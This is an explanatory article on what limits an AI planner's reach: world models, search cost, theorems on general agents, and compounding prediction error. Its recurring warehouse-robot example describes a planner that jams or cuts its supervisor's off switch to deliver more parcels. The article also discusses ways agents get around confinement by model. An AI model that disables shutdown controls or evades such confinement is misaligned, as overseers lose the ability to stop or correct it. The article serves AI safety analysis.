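# Search Procedure or World Model: What Limits How Far a Planner Can Reach

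## The parts of a planner and what limits its reach

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that picks its actions by comparing the futures it predicts for them. Examples include a chess program that works through the replies to each of its possible moves, and a robot arm whose software simulates several ways of pushing a block and carries out the one that ends best. Before such systems existed, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms hold mental working models of the physical world and try actions out on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the present-day term "world model" back to him.

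A planner's reach is the set of outcomes it can deliberately bring about. Some parts of a planner apply much more widely than others. An algorithm that searches for good sequences of moves need not contain anything specific to chess or warehouses, whereas a model of chess is only about chess. The model may therefore determine which parts of the world a planner can steer, while the search only finds the actions for doing so. This could be wrong, or true only under certain conditions, and testing it requires first separating a planner into its parts.

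### The parts

The world model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. Engineers can write it by hand, as with the rules of chess, or train it on data. Many researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates predicting outcomes from choosing actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. In its notation, the planner and the reward use the model's predictions but are not part of the model. For example, a weather emulator can simulate the future well without containing a planner.

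A rollout is the imagined future a program produces by repeatedly feeding a model's predictions back into the model. The number of steps ahead it covers is the planning horizon. Errors in the predictions are fed back too, so they can grow along the rollout, which researchers call compounding error.

The search procedure is the rule for generating and comparing candidate action sequences. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) makes the same division but calls only the search procedure the "planner". It adds that engineers still design most search procedures by hand, and that these procedures often need thousands of model calls per decision.

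Scoring tells the search which futures to prefer. It has two components. One is the goal, which may be a count of parcels delivered or, as in the experiments of *LaLa-World* (2026), an image of the scene that the robot should produce. The other is a value function, a learned estimate of how good a state is, which stands in for everything that happens after the horizon. For a sequence of actions a₁ … a_H that leads the model through states s₁ … s_H, a typical score is

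r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H) + V(s_H),

where r is the reward that the goal assigns to a state and V is the value function. Many planners omit V, and some look only at the last state.

A policy prior is a learned guess at good actions, and the search starts with those actions. The last part is the set of available actions, which limits the plans a planner can carry out. For example, a planner without an arm cannot carry out a plan that needs one.

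In some recent systems each part is a separate piece of software. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a tree search in which models trained on images and text supply both the policy prior and the value function, while a text-to-video model predicts what happens next. In other systems the parts are less distinct. A value-equivalent model need only predict rewards and values correctly, and may contain little information about the state of the world. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a more basic objection: agents that learn directly from reward, with no explicit model, tend not to divide into a model, a goal and a planner. For such agents there may be no clear answer to which part limits reach.

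### How the search works

Tree search starts from the current state, uses the model to predict where each possible action leads, then repeats this from the predicted states, following the promising branches further. The simplest version follows every branch. With b actions per step and a horizon of H steps, there are b^H sequences, which is manageable only when both b and H are small.

Monte Carlo tree search replaces completeness with repeated sampling. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, breaks each round into four steps:

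1. In selection, the program walks down the tree it has built so far, choosing an action at each state by a fixed rule. The best-known rule, UCT, takes the action with the highest value of x + c√(ln N / n), where x is the action's average result so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has visited the state, and c is a constant. The second term grows for actions that the program has neglected.
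2. In expansion, the program adds a new state to the tree, usually just one.
3. In the playout, it plays on from there to the end of the game, originally with random moves, and notes +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. In backpropagation, it passes that result back up the path, updating the average at each state along the way.

Over many rounds the tree grows lopsided because, as *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) explains, the procedure mostly searches the parts that look good so far. A value function can replace the playout, and a policy prior can bias the selection, without changing the procedure's basic structure.

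Model-predictive control (MPC) suits tasks with no final move, such as steering. The controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, observes the result, and plans again from there. Many current systems find each sequence by sampling. They draw a batch of random sequences, roll each one out in the model, keep the few that score best, draw the next batch near those, and repeat. Replanning corrects many mistakes because each new plan starts from a fresh observation, but it can't make up for something missing from the model. For example, if the model has no variable for a person standing in the doorway, a new camera image won't add one.

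### A warehouse robot with two models

In a simple example, a robot starts in the middle of a row of three cells. The right-hand cell contains a stack of parcels beside a door. The robot has three actions. It can move left, move right, or "use" whatever its current cell offers. In the right-hand cell, "use" pushes one parcel through the door. Moving into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The score is the number of parcels through the door after four steps. Three actions over four steps give 81 possible sequences, and the program rolls out every one and keeps the best.

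The first model contains only cells, parcels and a door. The best sequence is "right, use, use, use", which delivers three parcels. Five others deliver two, including "use, right, use, use". The middle cell is empty in this model, so the opening "use" looks like a wasted step before the best plan.

The real warehouse also has a supervisor, who wants only one parcel sent today, and an off switch on the wall of the middle cell. The supervisor switches the robot off as soon as the first parcel goes through the door. If the robot performs "use" in the middle cell, it jams the switch. Suppose the engineers add these facts to the model and change nothing else.

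| Sequence | Parcels predicted by the small model | Parcels predicted by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| right, use, use, use | 3 | 1 |
| use, right, use, use | 2 | 2 |
| right, use, use, left | 2 | 1 |
| left, right, right, use | 1 | 1 |

The winning sequence is now use, right, use, use, which jams the switch and then sends two parcels. The program also generated this sequence in the first run, among the same 81, but ranked it below that run's winner. It ranks higher now because its predicted future has changed, while the search code, the scoring rule and the list of actions are the same.

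This can happen even if the model doesn't represent the supervisor as a person. A learned model might predict only that the robot stops moving after the first parcel unless it has already performed "use" in the middle cell, and the ranking would be the same. The model only has to predict the consequences correctly, however it labels their causes.

A well-known earlier version of this example is Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), where the plans available to a box-pushing robot depend on whether its model includes the agent that watches it and can turn it off. *AI Risk Demos*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, proposes tree search for such toy models and notes that either a bigger search budget or a better model can change which plan is chosen.

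### Aiming at an outcome and causing it

With the small model, the supervisor's control works. The robot sends one parcel, she switches it off, and none of its 81 rollouts gave it a reason to interfere. But her control fails if the off switch's cable runs across the floor between the middle and right-hand cells, where the robot's wheels will cut it. Although the small model doesn't include the switch, the robot disables it by cutting the cable on its way to the parcels, then sends all three.

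A planner aims at an outcome when it picks a plan because its model predicts that outcome, either as the goal or as a step towards it. It causes an outcome when its actions bring the outcome about, whether or not its model predicted it. We can tell the two apart by moving the objects involved and checking whether the plan changes. If we hang the cable from the ceiling, the robot with the small model drives the same route and cuts nothing. If we move the switch to the left-hand cell, update the larger model and allow six steps instead of four, the robot with that model goes left first to jam the switch. A model therefore limits what a planner can aim at, but not what the planner's actions affect.

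Engineers regularly encounter accidental side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In another, a self-driving car drives fast through a puddle and soaks nearby pedestrians, which they attribute to the limited scope of the car's model. But the model may fail to predict the splash, or it may predict the splash while the score assigns no penalty to wet pedestrians. A better model would fix only the first problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues allow for something like the second when they note that an agent may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without any information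 that the scratch is undesirable.

Keeping a planner ignorant does not necessarily make it safe. A robot whose model leaves out the supervisor will not plan to get around her controls, but it will also not plan to avoid driving over her foot.

### Breadth and time

Reach has two dimensions. One is breadth of subject matter, such as whether a planner can aim only at outcomes involving parcels or also at outcomes involving software, people or chemistry. Chu and colleagues sort world models into physical, digital, social and scientific regimes, according to the kind of law their predictions must follow. These regimes provide a rough scale of breadth. The supervisor broadened the warehouse robot's reach from the physical regime into the social one.

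Reach in time is how far ahead an outcome can be and still influence which action the planner chooses next. It depends on the horizon, on how accurate predictions remain over a rollout, and on the value function, which can credit a state for benefits that arrive after the rollout ends. A chess program, for example, has long reach in time but almost no breadth.

The warehouse example shows that how far ahead a planner looks can matter as much as what its model contains. If the program keeps the larger model but its horizon is cut from four steps to three, it compares 27 sequences. Jamming the switch uses one step, the move uses another, and the last step sends a single parcel, which is no more than the robot can send without jamming anything. The model still includes the supervisor and the switch, but the robot no longer gains anything by interfering. Armstrong's later *Toy model of the AI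 control problem animated version* also keeps the rules of its small world fixed while deepening the lookahead, and the plan that blocks the camera appears only at the greater depths.

### Two rival claims

One claim is that the world model sets a planner's reach, because search is generic. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) describes planners as programs that must handle any problem that fits their class of model, without training on that problem. If the same program can plan deliveries or laboratory work depending on the description it receives, the description seems to determine which goals it can plan for. The Shanghai team holds a related view about learning. They argue that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system generalizes in the physical world, and that architecture and computing power affect only how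 efficiently the system approaches that limit.

The rival claim is that the search, the scoring or the available actions limit a planner's reach, and that a planner with an excellent model can still fail. Geffner provides a premise for this side too, noting that complete planning algorithms take time that grows exponentially, or worse, with the number of variables in the problem. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) make the claim directly in *IMWM* for robots that plan from camera images. They say that even when the predictions are perfect, the main constraint can be where the search uses its limited number of trials.

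The warehouse example unfairly favours the first claim because its search tries all 81 sequences and so cannot overlook the best one. Three actions over forty steps give about 12 quintillion sequences, too many for any program to try. The score and the available actions also matter in the example. If the score counted only the first parcel, jamming the switch would gain nothing, and if "use" worked only on parcels, no sequence could jam the switch. A planner can therefore aim at something only if its model includes it, but including it does not guarantee success. How often the model is the first part to limit a planner remains in dispute.

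Researchers in AI safety care about the answer because it bears on how to contain a capable system. *General agents need world models* (2025) argues that agents need more accurate models to reach harder goals, and lists bounding what agents can do among the consequences. If reach depends on the model, engineers might keep a planner away from some subject, such as its own off switch, by leaving that subject out of its model. Several proposals rely on this confinement by model. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead try to define the goal so that even a powerful system would avoid changing the world extensively.

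An agent can get around such confinement in at least two ways. A value function or policy prior learned from experience may carry the missing knowledge, because it can favour certain actions without predicting why they work. An agent with no model at all can also arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error, as Armstrong concedes in the original post, although someone might well notice its errors before it succeeds. Confinement is also harder because of how engineers now build models. They used to write or train a model for one task, so leaving out the supervisor took no effort. Many now begin with broad pretraining on very varied data, such as internet text or video, before giving the model any particular task. Such a model may well contain knowledge of supervisors and off switches from the start, and somebody would then have to find that knowledge and remove it.

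## Proofs about the cost of search and the knowledge behind general competence

Mathematical proof can settle part of the dispute over what limits a planner. Some theorems concern how much work a search requires even with a perfect model, and others concern how much an agent must know about its environment to perform well in it.

### The price of looking ahead

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a planner whose only source of information is a simulator. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a reward and a next state, drawn with the right probabilities. To choose an action, the planner tries each of its k actions C times from the current state, does the same from every resulting state, and continues to depth H. It then works back up from depth H, averaging over the C samples of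 each action and keeping the best action at each state. This takes about (kC)^H calls to the simulator.

With five actions and ten samples of each, a one-step plan takes 50 calls, a three-step plan takes 125,000 and a six-step plan takes about 16 billion.

The formula does not depend on the number of states in the environment, which may even be infinite. The planner only needs the average value of what follows, not the probability of each next state, and a sample can estimate an average well while missing most of the possible states. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

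The proof requires far more than the ten samples per action used for illustration. Suppose no reward exceeds 1, each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, and the planner must come within 0.2 of the best achievable total, which is at most 2. With five actions, the paper's formulas give a depth of 8 and nearly six million samples per action, or roughly 10^59 calls in all. Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. Sampling less at deeper levels cuts the running time to about its square root. If each action always has the same result, one sample is enough, and the six-step plan needs about 16,000 calls instead of 16 billion. A rough value function can also replace the zeros that the basic algorithm assigns at the bottom of the tree.

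No planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential search in every environment. The proof uses an environment shaped like a binary tree. At each step the planner goes left or right, and after H steps it reaches one of 2^H leaves, which is more than a billion when H is 30. One leaf, chosen at random, has a reward, and the others have none. Even a perfect simulator doesn't reveal which leaf has the reward until the planner tries it, so the planner has to keep trying leaves.

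The work this kind of search requires therefore doesn't depend on subject matter, but it grows steeply with depth. Adding the supervisor to the warehouse robot's model left it with the same 81 sequences to compare, but planning one more step ahead would have tripled that number.

The binary tree is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim that a planner's world model determines how far it can reach. The model includes the rewarding leaf and correctly predicts what happens there, but the planner probably won't find the leaf. A value function that identified the correct branch at each fork would lead the planner there in thirty steps. Knowledge can therefore replace search, but here that knowledge belongs in the value function, and a better world model would not help.

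### One search over every computable environment

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the extreme case of combining a general search with a broad model. AIXI is not told which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has observed. It weights each remaining program by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI then searches all possible sequences of actions and observations up to its horizon, averages the predicted rewards over the weighted programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

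AIXI uses the same exhaustive lookahead in every environment. It is universal because its mixture contains every computable environment. If the mixture contained only programs that simulate chess, the same search would produce an agent that could only play chess.

AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so it isolates the contribution of the model but cannot show how much the model matters to a planner when computation is limited. Nobody can compute its mixture exactly, and even if someone could, the exhaustive search would grow exponentially with the horizon, as in the binary tree. Its model class is enormous but excludes any environment that contains an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

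Joel Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer and described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). The program, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's exhaustive search with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and its mixture of all programs with a much narrower mixture of predictors, each of which uses a limited number of recent bits to predict the next bit of input. Context tree weighting (the CTW in the name), a technique from data compression, lets the program average over all of these predictors at once with little computation.

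Veness and colleagues gave the program no rules. It learned by acting in small test environments, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeated rock after winning with it. A model with a short memory can detect this habit, which depends only on the previous round. With enough experience, the program played almost optimally in the smaller environments. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Both the search and the model were approximations, so it is hard to attribute this failure to either one.

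### Why general competence requires a model

AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW have explicit models because their designers gave them models. Whether a capable agent needs a model at all is an older dispute. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* (also circulated as *General agents need world models*) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such a representation.

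The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be strung together in a fixed order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. They can also be joined as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

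The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It can be trained in any way and can choose actions by any method. The only requirement is that, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If the best agent would complete a repair 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must complete it at least 40% of the time.

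Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with even odds and an agent with δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.32 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.1 at depth 101. So even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if the goals are deep enough.

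The method is like inferring a gambler's beliefs from her bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 30% of attempts. The experimenter tells it that it will succeed if it first moves left and the door then opens at most k times in ten attempts, or if it first moves right and the door then opens more than k times. The robot's first move shows which outcome it considers more likely. When k is 2, moving right is the better bet, with a success probability of about 0.62. When k is 3, moving left is better, at about 0.65. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at k = 3, which puts the door's probability of opening near 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse bet when the two are close, so it may switch at 2, 3 or 4, and its choices only place the probability between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole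 model.

The bound is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.5 the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability. The theorem therefore does not require such an agent to distinguish the event from one that never happens. For example, the agent's model could omit a 1 in 100 chance that a supervisor reaches for the off switch during a shift.

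In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an influential theorem meant to establish a similar conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only, under strong assumptions, that the regulator's response to each state is fixed, so a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a model. Richens and colleagues' own theorem yields a model that can predict what the environment will do.

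### The experiment and the exception for short-sighted agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The extracted models were more accurate when the goals were deeper and when the agents had more experience. After 500 steps, the average error fell from 0.171 at the smallest depth setting of 10 to 0.155 at the largest of 600. After 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 over the same range, and most of that drop came by a setting of 50. The remaining error probably comes from what the agents hadn't learned about the environment, so better queries can't remove it.

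All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still worked because their average performance was good. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which tend to be very good at some tasks and very bad at others. However, these agents already planned with an explicit learned model. The extraction program had access only to their choices, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from behaviour, but not that an agent trained without a model would acquire one. The paper's only evidence for that claim is its proof.

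A second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that must be met immediately after their first action. None of the probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. To light a lamp with one press, for instance, the agent only has to know which button is more likely to work, not whether that button works 90% of the time or 20%. The proof uses the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Longer goals require the agent to compare chains of events, and a ranking of buttons is no longer enough.

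### Weaker assumptions

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The result covers agents that randomise only if their failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always do at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything about the environment. The guarantee is also looser for agents that randomise, with an error of up to about 0.14 for an event with even odds, δ = 0.25 and goals of depth 101, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't.

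Surprisingly, the extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the door and push it again, even if it can't tell where it is. Only the first move, which commits it to one of the bets, requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes adds that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The proof doesn't cover a robot that has to reproduce a camera image before its battery runs out, because that goal refers to an observation and has a deadline.

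Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. The original proof combines a huge number of possible sequences into each bet, but he needs only pairs of simple ones. With the sticky door, the robot might choose between having the door open once and having it stay shut several times in a row. A perfect agent would choose three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over one opening (0.30), but one opening over four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices are enough to place the door's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32.

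In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question a different assumption, that one failure rate applies to every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that never randomises and considers only the goal and the current state cannot maintain any failure rate below 100% for goals of unlimited depth. This might happen because small losses compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each subgoal does only about 37% as well as possible on a chain of 100, and less than 1% as well on a chain of 500. Richens and colleagues point out that their bound shrinks towards zero as goals get longer, but an agent of this kind cannot reach that limit.

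Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent on one transition at a time instead. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on whether a particular action leads from one state to another, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if it is wrong about others. For small failure rates, this gives a much tighter bound on the model's error, about 0.67% at depth 100 compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. The advantage disappears at high failure rates, because part of the remaining error doesn't shrink as goals get longer.

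Lu and colleagues also tried the idea in a maze with 625 cells, where an agent used a standard search algorithm, A*, to plan the shortest route with a model learned from limited exploration. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, the agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. The maze therefore shows that the same search can succeed or fail depending on the quality of the model. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because they used the true probabilities in their test and so knew where the model was good before placing the objects.

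### From the theorems to safety

Richens and colleagues see their result as hopeful for AI safety. Many proposals for supervising AI systems need an accurate model of the environment to check a plan before the system carries it out, and people may not be able to build one for environments they don't understand. If a capable agent must contain such a model, overseers could extract it by asking the agent to choose between goals, without access to its internal workings. So far this has worked in an environment with 20 states. Even at that size, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome to cover to recover every probability, and Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

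Confinement by model relies on the theorem's contrapositive, which is that an agent without an accurate model of off switches cannot reliably achieve a wide range of long goals that involve them. This gives the strategy some support. But the theorem is about broad competence, so it does not rule out that an agent without a model could learn to jam one switch by trial and error. The exception for myopic agents also shows that an agent's behaviour can suit its task perfectly even if the agent has no model.

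The proof also shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes the model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table that lists the right first move for every goal and history. An outsider could reconstruct the environment from the table, even though the agent would never predict anything. So we can't tell from the theorem whether a capable agent without an explicit model has a separate component that engineers could restrict.

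The 2025 theorem covers competence at many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, about agents that adapt to changed environments, to conclude that such competence requires less knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose a warehouse door has a lock and an indicator light that always change together. A robot can achieve every goal in the warehouse without knowing whether the lock controls the light or the light controls the lock. If somebody rewired the door, it would need to know. An agent could therefore satisfy the 2025 theorem and still be badly wrong about what happens when engineers modify its controls.

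Richens and colleagues need only n goals for each probability, and they suggest that some sets of simple tasks would give an agent enough knowledge to achieve, in principle, any goal in its environment. Engineers who trained an agent only on harmless tasks might therefore give it a complete model of its environment without intending to. The tasks would have to be varied, because the proofs recover each probability from goals that depend on it. Practice at pushing one door does not force an agent to learn about another. The risk is greatest for an assistant whose simple tasks bring it into contact with everything in a building, including the people who supervise it.

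Engineers also can't confirm that an agent lacks knowledge by watching it fail. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. Engineers therefore can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the agent has the wrong model or has the right one and plans badly with it. In the second case, a better search procedure could make the agent competent without further training on the subject.

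## How small prediction errors grow over a long plan

A better search procedure helps only if the model's predictions stay accurate for the length of the plan. The proofs about how much computation search needs assumed a perfect simulator, but learned models make errors, which can compound along a rollout. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges in 2026, although most of the mathematics about them is older.

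### The recursion

Suppose a robot's model predicts its position, and let e(k) be the largest possible distance between the predicted and true positions after k steps. At the next step the model starts from the wrong place. The real dynamics may carry two positions that are e(k) apart to positions up to L times as far apart, and the model adds a new error of up to ε. The bound therefore grows according to

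e(k+1) = L e(k) + ε.

If the rollout starts from an exact observation, e(0) is zero, e(1) is ε, e(2) is Lε + ε, and in general

e(k) = ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

The table shows the result for a model that is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, or one centimetre if the unit is a metre. The last two columns show how long a plan can be before the bound passes half a metre, first for this model and then for one that is ten times as accurate.

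| L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Longest plan within 0.5, ε = 0.01 | Longest plan within 0.5, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 18 steps | 41 steps |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 steps | 500 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | just under 0.10 | any length | any length |

When L is 0.9, each step shrinks the old errors by a tenth, so the total error never exceeds 0.1. When L is 1.1, the bound on the error after 50 steps is larger than most rooms, so it is no use for predicting where the robot would be. Making the model ten times as accurate slightly more than doubles the length of a usable plan when L is 1.1, compared with a tenfold increase when L is 1.

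### Why the system matters as well as the model

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random outcomes. They measured the distance between two probability distributions by how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. L can be the smaller of the model's stretching factor and the real system's. For deterministic linear models, no tighter bound is possible.

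A marble in a bowl has a small L because it ends up near the bottom wherever it starts. A pencil balanced on its point has a large L, since a tiny difference in its starting angle decides which way it falls. Engineers can't avoid this by training a smoother model. If the real system moves two nearby states far apart and the model keeps them together, the model must be badly wrong about at least one of them, so its error ε is large instead.

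Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how much the growth of prediction error depends on the system being predicted. They simulated simple systems with three state variables and one adjustable number that set how stable each system was. They trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs of each system and tested them on 100 others. In the stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady level. It rose quickly as the systems approached instability, and in the unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. The type of network and the way it was trained mattered less. Some of the error was unavoidable because the effect of each action changed at random from run to run. Removing the actions made the predictions about 100 times as accurate, but the error followed a similar pattern over time.

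The recursion is informative only if the one-step error is small everywhere, and a gap in the model breaks this condition. The small warehouse model predicts every step perfectly until the first parcel goes through the door. It is then completely wrong, because it leaves out the supervisor who switches the robot off. Accuracy in the earlier steps would not reveal this gap, so the recursion mainly describes how far ahead a model can predict what it already covers.

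### From wrong predictions to wrong values

A wrong prediction matters to a planner only if it changes the plan's estimated value. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a result now called the simulation lemma. If every probability and reward in a model is close enough to the truth, then the value the model predicts for any policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) is close to the real value.

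Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward counts γ times as much for every step of delay, so the planner in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Suppose the model's rewards are correct, but at each step it puts a share p of the probability on the wrong next states. The value it predicts is then wrong by at most

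γp / (1 − γ)².

If p is 1% and γ is 0.9, the planner looks about ten steps ahead, and the bound on the value error is 0.9 out of a maximum value of 10. If γ is 0.99, it looks about a hundred steps ahead, and the bound is 99 out of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the value error grows with the square of the effective horizon, whereas errors in the rewards add up only in proportion to it.

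Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the danger. Its usual proof charges the model for misplacing another 1% at every step, even after the charges add up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the real one, which is at least (1 − p)^t after t steps, and obtain the bound

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

This gives 0.83 out of 10 for the shorter horizon and about 50 out of 100 for the longer one. Errors of exactly this size occur when an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward. The loss from choosing a plan with the model can be up to twice as large, because the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one.

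The simulation lemma contains no L because it treats every wrong state as equally bad. That suits a board game, where a piece is either on a square or not. But the lemma is useless for a model that always places a robot one millimetre from its true position, because such a model is always wrong at the first step. The recursion handles that case better because it accounts for the size of the error.

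Kearns and Singh needed the lemma for an algorithm that explores an unfamiliar environment. The algorithm keeps a model of the states it has visited often enough to trust its estimates, and represents everything else as one extra state. It then plans either to collect rewards among the states it knows or to reach the extra one. A planner can therefore aim to leave the region its model covers, but not to reach a particular state outside that region.

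### Why it can help to look less far ahead

If errors grow with the horizon, a planner with a poor model may do better by planning fewer steps. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound that shows the trade-off. The real score uses a discount γ₀, but the planner may use a smaller γ, which makes it more short-sighted. With rewards of at most 1, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

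(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2 / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it is zero when γ equals γ₀. The second term is the loss from the model's errors. It rises with γ and falls with more data.

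Part of the rise comes from Π. A planner with no foresight takes the largest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, and with enough foresight at least 256 of them could be optimal. A planner with little data may then pick a policy that looks best only because of chance variation in the data, much as a statistical model with too many parameters fits noise.

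Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size. The real score used γ₀ = 0.99, equivalent to looking about a hundred steps ahead. They estimated each model from between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour, then planned with different values of γ. The best value rose with the amount of data, but on average stayed below about 0.65, or roughly three steps. The problems were tiny, so the three-step figure does not carry over to robots or games.

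They also ran UCT, the tree search described earlier, on the RockSample benchmark with an accurate simulator. An intermediate search depth again worked best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of sampled runs from 5,000 to 100,000. The search had too few samples to estimate the value of distant outcomes, which limited the useful depth just as a poor model would. A short useful horizon alone therefore does not show that the world model is the limiting part.

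Shortening the horizon also rules out some plans. The warehouse robot with the larger model stopped jamming its off switch when its horizon fell from four steps to three. A designer who shortened the horizon because the model was inaccurate would get the same result by accident, and might lose it by lengthening the horizon after more data improved the model.

### How search finds the model's mistakes

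The simulation lemma applies to any policy, including one chosen at random. A planner, however, picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Researchers call the second case model exploitation, although the planner need not have any information that the model is wrong.

Suppose one in a thousand action sequences takes the warehouse robot through a gap between two shelves. The model wrongly predicts that the robot will fit and rates this shortcut above every other route, but the robot would get stuck. A search that samples 100 sequences has about a 10% chance of including the shortcut, so it usually picks an ordinary route and the robot delivers the parcels. A search that samples 10,000 will almost certainly find the shortcut and choose it. With an accurate model, the extra search would have found a better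 route.

Overly pessimistic predictions do less damage than overly optimistic ones. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot won't fit through a usable gap, the planner takes a longer route and nobody notices the error.

Search also tends to lead into situations that are rare in the model's training data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, studied how much a program should rely on a learned model while improving its policy. They trained a model on data from one policy and measured its error as the program's policy moved away from that one. The error increased with the distance between the two policies, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

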